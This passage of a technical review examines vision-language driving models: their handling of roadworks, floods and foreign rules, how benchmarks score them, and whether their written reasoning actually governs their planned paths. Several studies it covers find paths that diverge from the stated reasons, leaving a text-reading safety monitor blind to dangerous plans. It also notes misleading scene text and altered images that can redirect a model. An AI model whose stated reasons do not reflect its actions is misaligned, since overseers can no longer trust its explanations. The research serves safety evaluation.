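Most of the models could explain a strange object fairly well once a red box marked it, but had more trouble noticing it without help. Gemini Pro explained marked objects almost as well as GPT-4V but scored less than half as much on the whole scene. GPT-4V tended to skip small obstacles unless the prompt made it go through categories such as vehicles, cones and barriers one by one.

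GPT-4V's lead in describing the whole scene and giving driving advice may be inflated, because it wrote the first draft of the reference answers before people revised them. All these models are now old. The test requires answers in words, so it can't show whether a VLM drives around a strange object better than a planner without language.

#### Misleading writing

A VLM can read a handwritten "road closed" sign that no engineer planned for. It can also read words and symbols that aren't meant for the driver, such as a stop sign or speed limit printed on the back of a lorry, or a traffic light in an advertisement. The model has to distinguish these from real signs, which is difficult because the tokens from both enter the same network in the same way, along with the developer's prompt. Somebody could also put up misleading writing on purpose.

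A car can check whether a sign is real without relying on its text. It can track whether the sign stays in place as the car approaches, since one printed on a lorry moves with the lorry. A map can confirm permanent signs, though not temporary ones. It also seems wise not to let text in the scene override other sensors, for example when the text implies that a blocked lane is clear. CODA-LM and the two datasets described below have no category for misleading writing, so their scores are little guide to how well models handle it.

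### Roadworks

Self-driving cars have had accidents at roadworks. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) was the first study to test the paths VLMs plan there. It sorted the failures into eight patterns. It also proposed a system that looks up a similar past failure and runs the code that corrected it, which can only help when a new failure resembles an earlier one.

*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ROADWork, a set of videos of roadworks in 18 cities. Each model receives three images and the car's recent path, and marks 15 points in the image to show where the car should be over the next six seconds. The first three models in the table had no training on these videos. The other rows show the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after successive kinds of training.

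| Model | Average error (pixels) | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.4 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.1 | 19.0% |
| Qwen, trained on recorded paths | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| Plus written reasons | 11.9 | 12.3% |
| Plus a stated direction, such as "steer left" | 11.0 | 11.5% |
| Plus a reward for following that direction | 10.7 | 7.0% |

According to Jiang and colleagues, general models detect the cones but base their reasoning on familiar things such as traffic lights and pedestrians. Some of their error probably comes from the task, since few models have been trained to draw a path in pixels.

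Examples of roadworks helped more than language did. Qwen's error fell by 7.4 pixels in total. Training on recorded paths alone removed about six of those, while adding written reasons removed only 0.2. Language mattered more for collisions, which fell from 11.5% to 7.0% when the model was rewarded for following its own stated direction. The model probably didn't earn that reward just by always announcing and planning "go straight", because that should have raised its error, which instead fell slightly.

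The average error in pixels mixes harmless errors with serious ones, because the same pixel error corresponds to a larger distance on the road farther from the camera. With the 1,663-pixel focal length used earlier and a camera 1.5 metres above the road, a vertical error of ten pixels is about 40 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, but roughly 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres.

### Roads without clear edges

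The *Impromptu VLA* dataset has about 80,000 clips selected from more than two million in eight public datasets. It covers roads with unclear boundaries (such as dirt tracks), temporary changes to traffic rules, unusual moving obstacles such as animals, and difficult conditions such as potholes, mud or snow. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sorted and labelled the clips, and people checked the labels.

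To measure what the Impromptu clips add, the developers trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter VLM, one on nuScenes alone and the other on Impromptu and then nuScenes. In NeuroNCAP, the simulator of staged dangers, training on Impromptu first cut the collision rate from 72.5% to 65.5% and raised the safety score from 1.77 to 2.15 out of 5. Most of the gain came in scenarios with oncoming vehicles, where collisions fell from 73% to 59%. With stationary obstacles, the case closest to a blocked road, collisions rose slightly, from 68% to 70%.

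The best planner without a language model in that comparison, BridgeAD-B, crashed in 72.6% of runs, almost exactly as often as the VLM without the extra clips. So the VLM's lead seems to come from the clips. Nobody reports training BridgeAD-B on those clips, which would show how much language adds. NeuroNCAP builds its scenes from nuScenes recordings of Boston and Singapore, so a better score on it is only indirect evidence of how well a model drives on dirt tracks.

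On Impromptu's own test clips, training cut the average path error from 6.62 to 0.69 metres. The untrained model was a general VLM that had never learned to plan a path, so a fairer comparison would be with a model trained on the same number of ordinary clips.

Indian roads are a good test for such models because many have no markings, and cars share them with animals, cyclists and pedestrians. *RoadscapesQA* (2026) covers Indian city streets, highways and narrow rural roads, including at night. Its questions are about counting, locating and describing objects, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can choose a path around them.

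### Foreign rules and driving on the left

Most road signs keep their meaning across borders. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) started with 34 signs from Russian traffic law and checked whether other countries had a sign or marking for the same rule. Countries that have signed the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals had equivalents for 92% of the signs on average. A VLM that has learned what a sign means in one country can therefore reuse much of that knowledge in another if it recognises the local design.

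Models have more trouble with rules that aren't on a sign. In GeoDrive-Bench, the test of driving questions from six countries, Ma and colleagues found that the open models' accuracy on the same kind of task varied by tens of percentage points between countries. Most errors came from a lack of knowledge about local rules, and fewer from misreading the image.

Adding the relevant rule to the prompt fixed much of this. But accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained the wrong country's rule, or when the right one was buried in a long document about several countries. The models evidently applied the rule they were given whether or not it fitted the scene. The country a car is in is usually known, so its software can select the right rules to put in the prompt. Ma and colleagues also trained a model to give the same answers without the rulebook in its prompt as it would with it. The retrained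 model did at least as well as the original did with the relevant rule in its prompt.

#### Trained in China, tested abroad

For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200,000 examples from China and tested it in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and elsewhere. The model's descriptions scored about 92 out of 100 in every region, but it scored only 12 to 13 for choosing the right manoeuvre. The same model scored 30 when trained and tested on a worldwide mix.

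Wang and colleagues conclude that a change of region harms planning most. The scores for manoeuvres support this, but the overall planning score does not. That score, which also covers the shape and position of the path, was 57 to 63 abroad and 51 for the worldwide mix. The regions have different test clips, and some may be easier. The experiment is better evidence that models carry over the wrong driving habits than that their paths get worse.

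They also trained a model only on countries that drive on the right and tested it in countries that drive on the left. Its descriptions and spatial judgements again held up better than its planning.

Two studies tested planners without a VLM in cities where traffic drives on the other side of the road from where they trained, with different results. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), a planner trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, also kept left in a simulation of Boston. One of its cars drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. In *TerraZero* (2026), a planner trained only on maps of American cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, against 0.748 for a version that had trained on Singapore too.

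The *TerraZero* planner had learned to follow the map's lane layout, whichever side the lanes were on. A VLM that works from camera images has to infer the direction of travel from arrows, signs and other cars. On an unmarked, empty road it may have only its training to rely on, so it makes sense for the car's software to specify which side to use.

### Flooded roads

On a flooded road, cameras show the surface of the water but not the road underneath. Current perception systems largely fail to detect standing water and can't estimate its depth, according to *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (2026), and developers of highly automated cars typically exclude flooded roads from the conditions their cars may drive in.

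A few centimetres can decide whether a road is passable. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) puts the depth at which an electric car's battery may overheat dangerously at about 15 to 25 centimetres. It trains an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate depth, using about 610,000 computer-generated images of vehicles standing in water. A model could use general knowledge of vehicle sizes to judge the depth in such images, though not in a picture of an empty underpass. For example, if a wheel is 65 centimetres tall and half of it is under water, the water is about 32 centimetres deep.

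Real recordings of flooded roads have been scarce. Puddle-1000, one of the main public datasets, has only 985 images. *FRED* (2026) adds recordings from a full set of vehicle sensors. Until models can judge water depth reliably from a moving car, the sensible use of a VLM is to recognise the flood and have the car stop or take another route.

### Scoring a scene with several safe responses

A driver who meets a blocked lane can often pass on either side or wait. A score based on distance to the human driver's route penalises a model for choosing a different safe path. Guan and colleagues warn that distance scores alone are limited evidence of safe driving, and on rare events they can be badly wrong.

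WOD-E2E, Waymo's dataset of rare events, includes human ratings of possible driving paths. It has 4,021 segments of driving, recorded by eight cameras that cover the full surroundings, in 11 categories that include roadworks, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris. Software generates up to 64 possible paths for the moment when the driver has to react, then narrows them to about a dozen. Trained raters pick three, at least one of which must be a good response, and score them from 0 to 10. They take off two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or poor progress.

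A model's path then gets the score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or more, it may be up to 4 metres off lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half for a car that is barely moving. If $s$ is the raters' score, $\Delta$ the model's distance from the rated path and $\tau$ the tolerance, the model gets

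$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}, \qquad r = \max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{long}}}{\tau_{\text{long}}}, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right)$$

The software uses whichever rated path gives the highest result, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

#### A mattress in the middle lane

Suppose a mattress lies 30 metres ahead in the middle lane of a one-way street with three lanes. The car is travelling at 11 m/s, and the human driver passed on the left. Positions are in metres ahead and metres to the left, after three and five seconds. The raters scored these paths:

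- Pass on the left, through (30, 3) and (50, 3.5): 10 points.
- Pass on the right, through (30, −3) and (50, −3.5): 9 points.
- Brake and stop before the mattress, at (22, 0) and then (24, 0): 6 points.

Three models propose the following:

| Planned path | After 3 s | After 5 s | Average distance from the human's path | Rater score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the right | (30, −3) | (50, −3.5) | 6.5 m | 9.0 |
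| Pass on the left, but faster | (34.8, 3) | (57, 3.5) | 5.9 m | 8.2 |
| Drive straight into the mattress | (30, 0) | (50, 0) | 3.3 m | 4.0 |

The path into the mattress is the best of the three by distance, but the rater score reverses the order. The faster path is 4.8 metres too far ahead after three seconds, so $r$ is 1.2 and it scores 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3. After five seconds it is within the tolerance and scores 10, for an average of 8.2. The path into the mattress is far from every rated path, so it gets the minimum score of 4. Without that minimum, it would average about 0.9.

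Rater scores have flaws too. A model that passes 0.9 metres closer to the mattress than the human did can still score 10, even if it almost touches the mattress. A safe path that no rater picked may score 4, the same as a crash. The test is also still open-loop. But the scores clearly measure something different from distance, since Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the two across 19 entries.

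### Do planners with language score higher?

Planners with and without language models can be compared directly on WOD-E2E because they were scored on the same hidden test. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiles most of these results. The last column covers the "spotlight" scenes, which Waymo selected by hand as especially challenging.

| Planner | Language model | Rater score | Spotlight scenes |
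|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.54 | 6.67 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.56 | 6.94 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.78 | 6.65 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.99 | 6.89 |
| RAP | No | 8.04 | 7.20 |
| DriveMA (2 billion parameters) | Yes | 8.06 | 7.25 |
| DriveMA (4 billion) | Yes | 8.08 | 7.17 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, adjusted | Yes | 8.14 | not reported |

The top result, from October 2026, is in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which adds a controller that adjusts how strongly Alpamayo's written reason steers its path. This system beats RAP by 0.09 points, a small lead on a scale from 4 to 10. RAP doesn't start from a language model, as *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) confirms. On the spotlight scenes, where general knowledge should matter most, RAP scores between the two versions of DriveMA.

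Even this small lead may not come from language. Zheng and colleagues' VLM scored 7.74, slightly below UniPlan, when trained to output a path directly. Having it state an action first, such as "decelerate", raised the score to 7.80, and extra training on driving questions and actions raised it to 7.89. The rise to 8.06 came from reinforcement learning on 479 scenes scored by Waymo's raters, with the rater score as part of the reward, and a planner without language could train on those ratings too.

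Xu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps language-model planners learn more from additional datasets. The scores don't support this well. AutoVLA used two additional datasets and scored 7.56, while HMVLM, which also reasons in writing, used none and scored 7.74.

In *Vision and Language* (2026), adding a vision-language model's (VLM's) summary of the scene to an existing planner worsened the planner's rater scores, including at roadworks and around debris. The summary was a single list of numbers for the whole scene, which may be too coarse to show where the cones are. A VLM that reasons about particular objects could do better. *Alpamayo-R1* provides some evidence for this, since its error on hard cases was 12% lower than that of the same model without written reasons.

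## Does the reasoning it writes determine how it drives?

A driving model may write "slow down because a ball has rolled into the lane" and then plan a path that slows the car. The sentence explains the path only if the path depends on the text and the text depends on the scene. That means the model would have planned a different path if it had written something else, and would have written something else if there had been no ball.

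A model's written reasoning can describe the scene accurately without determining how the car drives, or the reverse. A model may describe a ball correctly but slow down only because the car was already slowing. It may also report a ball that isn't there and brake because of it. An engineer who investigates a near miss needs the text to match the scene and the path to follow from the text. If the path doesn't follow from the text, correcting the model's reasoning won't correct its driving, and a monitor that reads the text can miss a dangerous path. If the text doesn't match the scene, the log is a false record of what happened.

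*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. NVIDIA's finding that reasoning reduced the error on hard cases by 12% is evidence only that the reasoning is functional. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane and the model writes that it will change lanes. If that reasoning is faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the car go straight on.

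### Training models with parts removed

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained several copies of the same VLM, leaving something different out of the training samples each time. They built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from nuPlan. Each sample has images from eight cameras at a single moment, plus text with the car's speed, its movements over the last three seconds and the next point on its route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning. It received the true positions of nearby objects and the path the human driver went on to take, and had to explain that path without mentioning that it had been given future information.

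The models, mostly versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned to plan the next three seconds. These are their results on nuPlan test scenes, with scores out of 100:

| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | ADE (m) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45% |
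| No history | 82.82 | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09% |
| No history or ego state | 57.70 | 81.32 | 2.04 | 5.27% |
| No history, ego state or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58% |

The model without images or written reasoning did as well as the model with both. This held even in the scenes that Song and colleagues class as hard, such as turns and lane changes, where it scored 91.5 and the full model scored 91.3. Their "reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis" is that current training produces models that plan mainly from the car's own state and history and write their reasoning as a by-product.

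The low scores in the last two rows are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Images from a single moment don't show how fast the car is moving, and a model that misjudges the speed by 1 m/s is three metres off after three seconds, however well it reasons. The first three rows are stronger evidence, because removing the reasoning and the images did not reduce performance.

Song and colleagues also tested the full model after training by replacing the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The open-loop score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. When they replaced the images with a contradictory scene, it fell to 92.36. But a scene loses points for distance only if the average error exceeds 8 metres or too many planned paths stray more than 6 metres from the human driver's. The path could therefore have moved a metre or two after a swap without affecting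 the score.

#### Attention and a mirrored past

Song and colleagues then measured attention in a version with extra reinforcement learning. While this model wrote its reasoning, the images' share of the attention rose from 2.9% in the early layers to 11.5% in the final one. While it wrote the path, the shares were:

| Layer | Images | Ego state, history and route | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
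| Early | 2.5% | 11.5% | 17.1% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 17.9% | 21.1% |
| Final | 1.8% | 27.0% | 19.4% |

Other text took up the rest. Song and colleagues conclude that the plan relies almost exclusively on the ego state, history and route. The table doesn't really show that, because the reasoning got more attention than those inputs in the early and middle layers, and nearly a fifth of the attention at the end. Attention also isn't the same as influence, since information from the images could reach the path through the reasoning tokens, which the model wrote while attending to the images.

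Song and colleagues ran a more convincing test. They mirrored the car's recent path left to right, so that a merge from the left became a merge from the right, without changing the images or the current speed. The planned path changed direction too. In every output they inspected, the model's written reasoning still correctly supported one direction, such as a left turn, but its planned path went the other way.

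They also gave the model a false sideways speed equal to 10% of its forward speed. At 10 m/s, a car drifting like this would end up 3 metres to the side after three seconds. The model's paths moved about twice as far, by 5.9 metres on average. Cars hardly ever slide sideways, so this input is more unusual than Song and colleagues' word "minor" suggests, which may explain part of the overreaction. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, moved its paths by 2.6 metres.

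A model's text can evidently describe the scene better without having more influence on the path. Song and colleagues rewarded the model for mentioning the traffic lights, signs and road users that mattered, and it came to mention more than 70% of them. With the same false speed, its path still moved by 5.8 metres.

#### Is three seconds long enough?

A car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be over the next three seconds, so a reason such as "a child may follow the ball" matters more over a longer period. NVIDIA's results for *Alpamayo-R1* are consistent with this. On hard cases, reasoning reduced the error of the best of six paths by 2.5 centimetres over three seconds (from 0.315 to 0.290 metres) and by 12.6 centimetres over six seconds.

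The other traffic in Song and colleagues' closed-loop test also followed its recorded path whatever the tested car did. The model never had to negotiate a merge or predict whether another driver would give way, situations where reasoning about intentions might help. The researchers trained the models themselves, at a size of about 7 billion parameters. The experiments show that a model can learn to drive well by this measure without using its reasoning, but other driving VLAs may still use theirs.

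### Changing the words and watching the path

Manalu and colleagues tested four VLAs that other groups had trained: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1 (the released version of *Alpamayo-R1*) and Alpamayo 1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, put it back and had the model plan a path from it with the same images. They used five edits:

- Delete: remove the text.
- Filler: replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens, such as full stops.
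- Swap: insert the decision from another scene.
- Rewrite: have a language model change the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right".
- Negate: insert a fixed sentence that denies the decision, for example that the road is clear and there is no need to stop.

Any change of wording can shift the path slightly, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore paraphrased each text and subtracted the shift caused by the paraphrase. If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

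The table shows each edit's effect as a percentage of the camera effect. The first two rows cover 799 scenes from DriveLM, and the others cover 349 driving events from an NVIDIA dataset.

| Model | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Camera effect (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% | 2.37 |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% | 2.58 |
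| Alpamayo 1 | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. This is expected for ORION, because its planner doesn't take the sentence as input. AutoVLA takes its own text as input before choosing its movements, so it could have followed the decision in the changed text, but it mostly didn't.

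Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, but deleting its text moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. A wrong sentence can apparently change the model's path for the worse. Deleting the sentence probably has little effect on ordinary scenes because it repeats what the action decoder can already get from the images.

A blank camera is an extreme and unusual input, so 19% of its effect could be a lot or a little, and the percentages don't show how much of the decision comes from text and how much from images. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 2.1 metres. If a car travelling at 10 m/s braked gently at 1 m/s² instead of keeping its speed, it would end up about 20 metres further back after 6.4 seconds. A model that fully followed such a change would move its path much further than 2 metres, though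 a small shift to the other side of the lane might take only 1 metre.

#### Does the car go the way the model wrote?

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path matched the unedited text in scenes where a model had written that it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, both close to chance.

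This looks damning for the Alpamayo models, but the side on which a path ends is a poor test of a nudge. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset to gain clearance from an obstacle. The car may be back in the middle of its lane when the path ends. On a bend, the road itself decides the side. A car that travels a distance $s$ along a curve of radius $R$ ends up to the side of its original heading by about

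$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

At 10 m/s, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 400 metres, it ends up 64² / 800 = 5.1 metres to the right of its original line of travel. If it moved half a metre left around a parked van on the way, as the model wrote it would, the test still counts this as a contradiction.

The distances between typical paths support the same conclusion. AutoVLA's median "left" and "right" paths ended 7 metres apart, as expected for turns. Alpamayo 1.5's ended 1 centimetre apart, which suggests that many of its statements were about nudges. A fairer test would measure the car's largest offset from the middle of the lane while it passes the obstacle. Until someone does this, the 71 of 155 result is weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself.

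AutoVLA's paths nearly always matched its text, but changing the meaning of the text hardly changed the paths. Most likely, both come from the same source, such as the images or the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives. A passenger could use the text to predict what the car will do next, but the agreement between text and path doesn't show that the car acts for the stated reason.

#### Removing the stated cause

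Manalu and colleagues tested whether the text reflects the scene by erasing the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and running the model again. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 by Alpamayo 1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new text never treated the missing object as still present. This is the most encouraging result in the study because it means the models weren't just writing what usually fits that kind of street.

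It is also a fairly easy standard to meet, since a model can stop mentioning a truck and still give a false reason in its place. The path also didn't always change when the written reasoning did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. When the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same.

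### Do these models use their cameras or not?

Song and colleagues found that a model can plan as well without images as with them. In Manalu and colleagues' study, blanking the cameras moved four models' paths by 2.4 to 3.3 metres, so those models clearly use the images. The two results seem to conflict, but they can be reconciled.

Training a model without images shows whether it needs them to score well, while blanking the cameras of a trained model shows whether that model depends on them. The results can differ because a model could learn to judge the speed of the car ahead from images, even if knowing that its own car had been slowing would have been enough to score well.

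The time covered also matters. If a blank camera makes a model misjudge its acceleration by a constant amount, the average displacement grows with the square of the time. Alpamayo 1.5's 3.28 metres over 6.4 seconds would then correspond to 3.28 × (3 / 6.4)² = 0.72 metres over three seconds. In Song and colleagues' test, the full model and the blind one were on average 0.33 and 0.32 metres from the human driver's path, so their paths could have been up to 0.65 metres apart on average. Assuming a constant error is crude, but the estimate shows that much of the apparent conflict could come from the longer horizon.

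Song and colleagues' models probably do rely less on vision, since swapping the whole scene barely affected their scores. The two studies' results are more consistent on the role of the text. In both, changing what the model had written affected the driving much less than changing its most important inputs.

### What can an observer learn from the text?

The text may help to predict the path even if it doesn't control it. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Same, Act Differently*, gave a separate language model only the reasons that Alpamayo had written for 1,181 clips and asked whether the planned path came to a stop within 6.4 seconds. The language model was right 84.3% of the time. Always answering "no" would have scored 75.5%, since only 24.5% of the paths stopped. The text helped more than this small gap suggests, because the path stopped 64% of the time when the language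 model predicted a stop, compared with 6% when it predicted that the car would keep going.

But the same words often went with different paths. Alpamayo wrote only 258 different reasons for the 1,181 clips, and 36.9% of the clips had a reason that also appeared with the opposite outcome. The most common reason, keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, where the car planned to travel anywhere from 10 to 208 metres. That reason may well have been true every time, but it isn't specific enough for a supervisor to judge whether the car will brake hard enough. Feng and colleagues also showed that deliberately altering the images can make the path dangerous while the text stays the same, and concluded that a safety monitor has to check the path itself.

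In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) garbled the instructions given to the two Alpamayo models, as a faulty speech-recognition system might. Both the reasoning and the path often changed, but the size of one change was only weakly related to the size of the other. A somewhat weak relationship is natural, because replacing "left" with "right" reverses the meaning of a sentence but may move the path by only a metre. It is harder to explain why the path sometimes changed a lot when the reasoning text barely changed.

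### Can rewards tie the reason to the action?

NVIDIA tries to remove the mismatch through training, by rewarding *Alpamayo-R1* when a program finds that the path matches the decision in the text. Manalu and colleagues' results offer some support for this approach. They report that Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning and Alpamayo 1 did not, and that only Alpamayo 1.5 responded consistently when the meaning of its text changed. The effect of negating the decision rose from 3% of the camera effect in Alpamayo 1 to 18% in Alpamayo 1.5.

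Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that when garbled instructions changed the reasoning, the driving became less safe more consistently in Alpamayo 1.5 than in Alpamayo 1. This would be expected if the reward tied the path more closely to the text, because bad reasoning would then do more harm. However, Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, which Alpamayo 1 does not, and this may account for some of the difference.

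Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, are more doubtful. They had a person compare the reasons that an Alpamayo model wrote before and after reinforcement learning in 200 scenes. The paths often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. So they trained a critic, called Pinocchio, that checks more than the match between decision and path. It checks five links:

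- Does the description fit the image?
- Does the justification follow from the description?
- Does the stated action follow from the justification?
- Does the path carry out the stated action?
- Does the path fit the justification?

They trained a planner on American roads, using the critic's verdicts as a reward, and tested it on German roads. The table gives the path error and the share of outputs in which all five links held.

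| Training | ADE (m) | All five links hold |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reward for matching the reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Reward for an accurate path and the five links | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Training can clearly make the text and the path match better, but the path becomes slightly less accurate. The size of the gain is less certain, because Gemini labelled the critic's training data and also judged the results. On 100 examples, though, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link.

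Foutter and colleagues note that passing all five checks doesn't prove that the path came from the text. A model could choose its path internally first, then write text to match it. In AutoVLA, the path can match the text well even though the text has little control over it.

They also looked for a practical benefit in unfamiliar danger, using Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars in the wrong lane to 66 scenes. Their planner identified the hazard in its text and reacted to it for that reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The difference is only two scenes, though they describe it as 1.6 times better. More tellingly, their planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes but its text did so in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted sensibly to a hazard without an adequate reason in the text.

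#### How obedient should the path be?

Under the strictest definition that Foutter and colleagues give, the scene may influence the path only through the text. This seems impossible for a real car, because a 20-token sentence can't contain the exact shape of the lane. It also seems undesirable, because the Alpamayo models often failed to mention a red light in the simulator tests described earlier, and a car that acted only on their text would have driven through it.

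A more sensible requirement is that a stated decision should limit what the car does. If the model writes that it will stop for a pedestrian, the planned path should include that stop, and if someone edits the pedestrian out of the images, both the decision and the path should change. The planner can still use the images to brake for something the text left out.

### Letting stated facts veto a path

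Developers can also build the link between words and driving outside the network, where they can inspect it. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) left Drive-JEPA, a planner without a language model, unchanged and trained a VLM to fill in a fact sheet about each scene. The sheet included details such as the colour of the traffic light, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the distance the car can travel before it has to stop.

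They fed the facts to trained networks, either one that re-ranks the planner's proposed paths or a retrained version of the planner's final part. In a separate approach, they used fixed rules to remove any proposed path that conflicted with the facts, for example by crossing the stop line at a red light or passing within half a metre of a pedestrian. The planner then took the highest-ranked remaining path.

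To check whether the facts themselves helped, they compared the rules with a control that changed the path in the same scenes but ignored the facts, and compared versions of the trained networks with and without facts. Scores are out of 100 on a set of difficult scenes, where the planner alone scored 41.2. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| How the facts were used | Score | Gain over the comparison |
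|---|---|---|
| Rules, with the VLM's facts | 43.6 | +2.0 (−0.1 to +4.2) |
| Rules, with exact facts from maps and labels | 45.6 | +3.6 (+1.7 to +5.6) |
| Input to the re-ranking network | 35.5 | −1.1 (−2.9 to +0.6) |
| Input to the retrained planner | 39.4 | −1.4 (−3.4 to +0.6) |

The re-ranking network used the facts, since removing them changed its choice in more than a third of the scenes, but they didn't improve its choices. Both networks scored below the original planner even without facts, so a better-designed network might still benefit from them.

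The rules gave a clear gain when they used exact facts, but the gain from the VLM's own facts could be chance. The VLM missed about a third of the red lights in real images. Jain and colleagues checked the 1,221 cases where the rules had changed the path, and the stated fact matched the simulator in only 40%. An engineer can look up which fact changed the car's path in each case, which isn't possible with Alpamayo's sentences, but that fact will often be wrong.

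The benefit also depends on how good the planner already is. Jain and colleagues built a stronger system around Drive-JEPA that scored 51.8 without any stated facts. Limiting the length of its path to the VLM's estimate of the free distance added only 0.3 points, and it lowered the score by 2.0 on a set of more ordinary scenes. In the 3% of those ordinary scenes where the original planner failed, the limit helped, but facts from the wrong scene helped about as much, so the gain seems to have come mainly from stopping earlier, whether or not the facts matched the scene.

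A fixed fact sheet also loses some of the appeal of a VLM, because the rules can act only on entries that somebody has planned for. The sheet has an entry for a pedestrian in the road but none for a child who may be about to follow a ball.

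## Do test scores predict how it drives?

DriveSTA-Scale, a planner that runs without a language model, scored 95.6 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a widely used test of short driving plans. When the same planner drove in a simulator, it completed only 56% of the route on average (Rao, Tang and colleagues, *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, 2026). Tests of driving models range from answering questions about a picture to driving on public roads. The more realistic tests take more time and money, so most published scores come from the less realistic ones.

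### Questions and recorded paths

Questions about images are the type of test least like driving. The model never has to steer, and it can gain points from a question's wording or a lenient grader. Picking "slow down" from a list also doesn't show that the model can plan a path that slows the car in time.

Measuring the distance to a human driver's recorded path is a closer test of driving, since the model has to plan. But planners with small errors don't reliably drive well. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares the path errors of seven planners with their driving scores in CARLA. The correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven planners, that could be chance. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score.

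In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues found that a simple network given only the car's own state, such as its speed and acceleration, rivalled the best camera-based planners on nuScenes. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the test of that name, points to two flaws in how researchers used nuScenes. About 75% of the scenes involve driving straight, so a network can do well by continuing the car's recent motion. Most planners also received a direction command that researchers had derived from where the human driver ended up, which revealed part of what the planners were supposed to predict.

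### How a small steering error grows

Tests on recorded drives also hide errors that build up. Suppose a model steers about a sixth of a degree too far to the left on a straight road, at 10 m/s. In a car with 2.8 metres between its axles, this bends the path with a curvature of about 0.001 per metre. After a distance $s$, the car is off its line by

$$\text{offset} \approx \frac{0.001 \times s^2}{2}$$

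That is 0.05 metres after one second, 0.20 after two and 0.45 after three, so the ADE is 0.23 metres. This would look like a good result, since Song and colleagues' planners had an ADE of about 0.33 metres over the same time. An open-loop test resets the error to zero at each recorded image, so the score never gets worse.

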